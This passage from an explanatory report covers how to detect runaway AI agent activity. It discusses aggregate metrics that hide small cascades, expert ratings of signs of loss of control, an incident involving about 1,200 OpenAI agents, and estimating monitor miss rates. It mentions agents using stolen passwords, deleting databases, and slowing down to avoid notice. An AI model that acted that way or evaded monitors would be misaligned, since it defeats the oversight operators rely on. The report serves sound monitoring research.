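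A cascade that stays small can escape notice and still do harm. Suppose a service handles 10,000 actions a minute, and one group of agents receives 10 outside requests a minute. If *R* in that group rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its activity grows from 20 actions a minute to 100, but the service's total rises by only 0.8%. Counting each group separately would reveal the fivefold increase, but it would also give the operator many more series to watch and more false alarms, as England's health agency has found with its 12,000 series. The harm may not depend on volume, because an agent needs very few requests to use a stolen password or delete a database.

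Normal agent work is also a poor baseline. Requests to language models are bursty, and commits on GitHub doubled in four months as coding agents spread.

The speed of activity isn't much better evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization Arcadia Impact, used published research and interviews with 14 experts to rate twelve signs that an AI system might be operating outside human control. The only sign it rated low in value was continuous activity at a non-human pace, such as several days of nonstop code commits or posts less than a millisecond apart, because it is "easily mimicked". Legitimate programs work at that pace too, and an agent trying to avoid attention can slow down.

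Bollinger and colleagues gave high ratings to work that goes far beyond what a task requires and to advanced methods used for trivial goals. They did the same for traffic to the companies that run large AI models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to keep contacting it. Where traffic goes may therefore be more informative than how fast it arrives. These ratings are expert judgments from June 2026, and nobody had yet tested them against a confirmed loss of control.

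### Measuring a real base rate

None of these sources shows how often runaway activity occurs among agents in ordinary use. The three monitoring studies used benchmark tasks, and METR investigated the OpenAI agents because something had already gone wrong. The share of OpenAI's agents that joined the incident (1,200 divided by the number launched) can't tell us how often such incidents occur, because the agents influenced one another and so aren't independent cases.

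A real base rate would require complete records from a defined set of deployments over a fixed period, including the many runs that raised no alarm. The records should show:

- when people, timers or other programs started each piece of work
- which earlier action, message or shared file prompted each later one
- when operators launched new batches or changed a model
- how much activity the owner had authorized

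Reviewers would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as runaway activity, and to treat linked agents as one incident. They should judge cases without knowing whether the monitor had raised an alarm. CURA could check each run against a known correct result, but for most ordinary work somebody has to decide whether the activity was wanted.

Reviewers who check only the alarms won't find the events the monitor missed. Suppose a company records a million independent jobs and its monitor flags 5,000, of which 50 turn out to be runaway activity. Reviewers also examine a random 10,000 of the other 995,000 and find two more. That suggests about 199 missed events, a base rate of about one in 4,000 and a detection rate of only 20%. With just two events in the sample, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 720, so the base rate could be as low as one in 13,500 or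 as high as one in 1,300. Narrowing that range would take a much larger sample, or records pooled from several companies that define a runaway event the same way.
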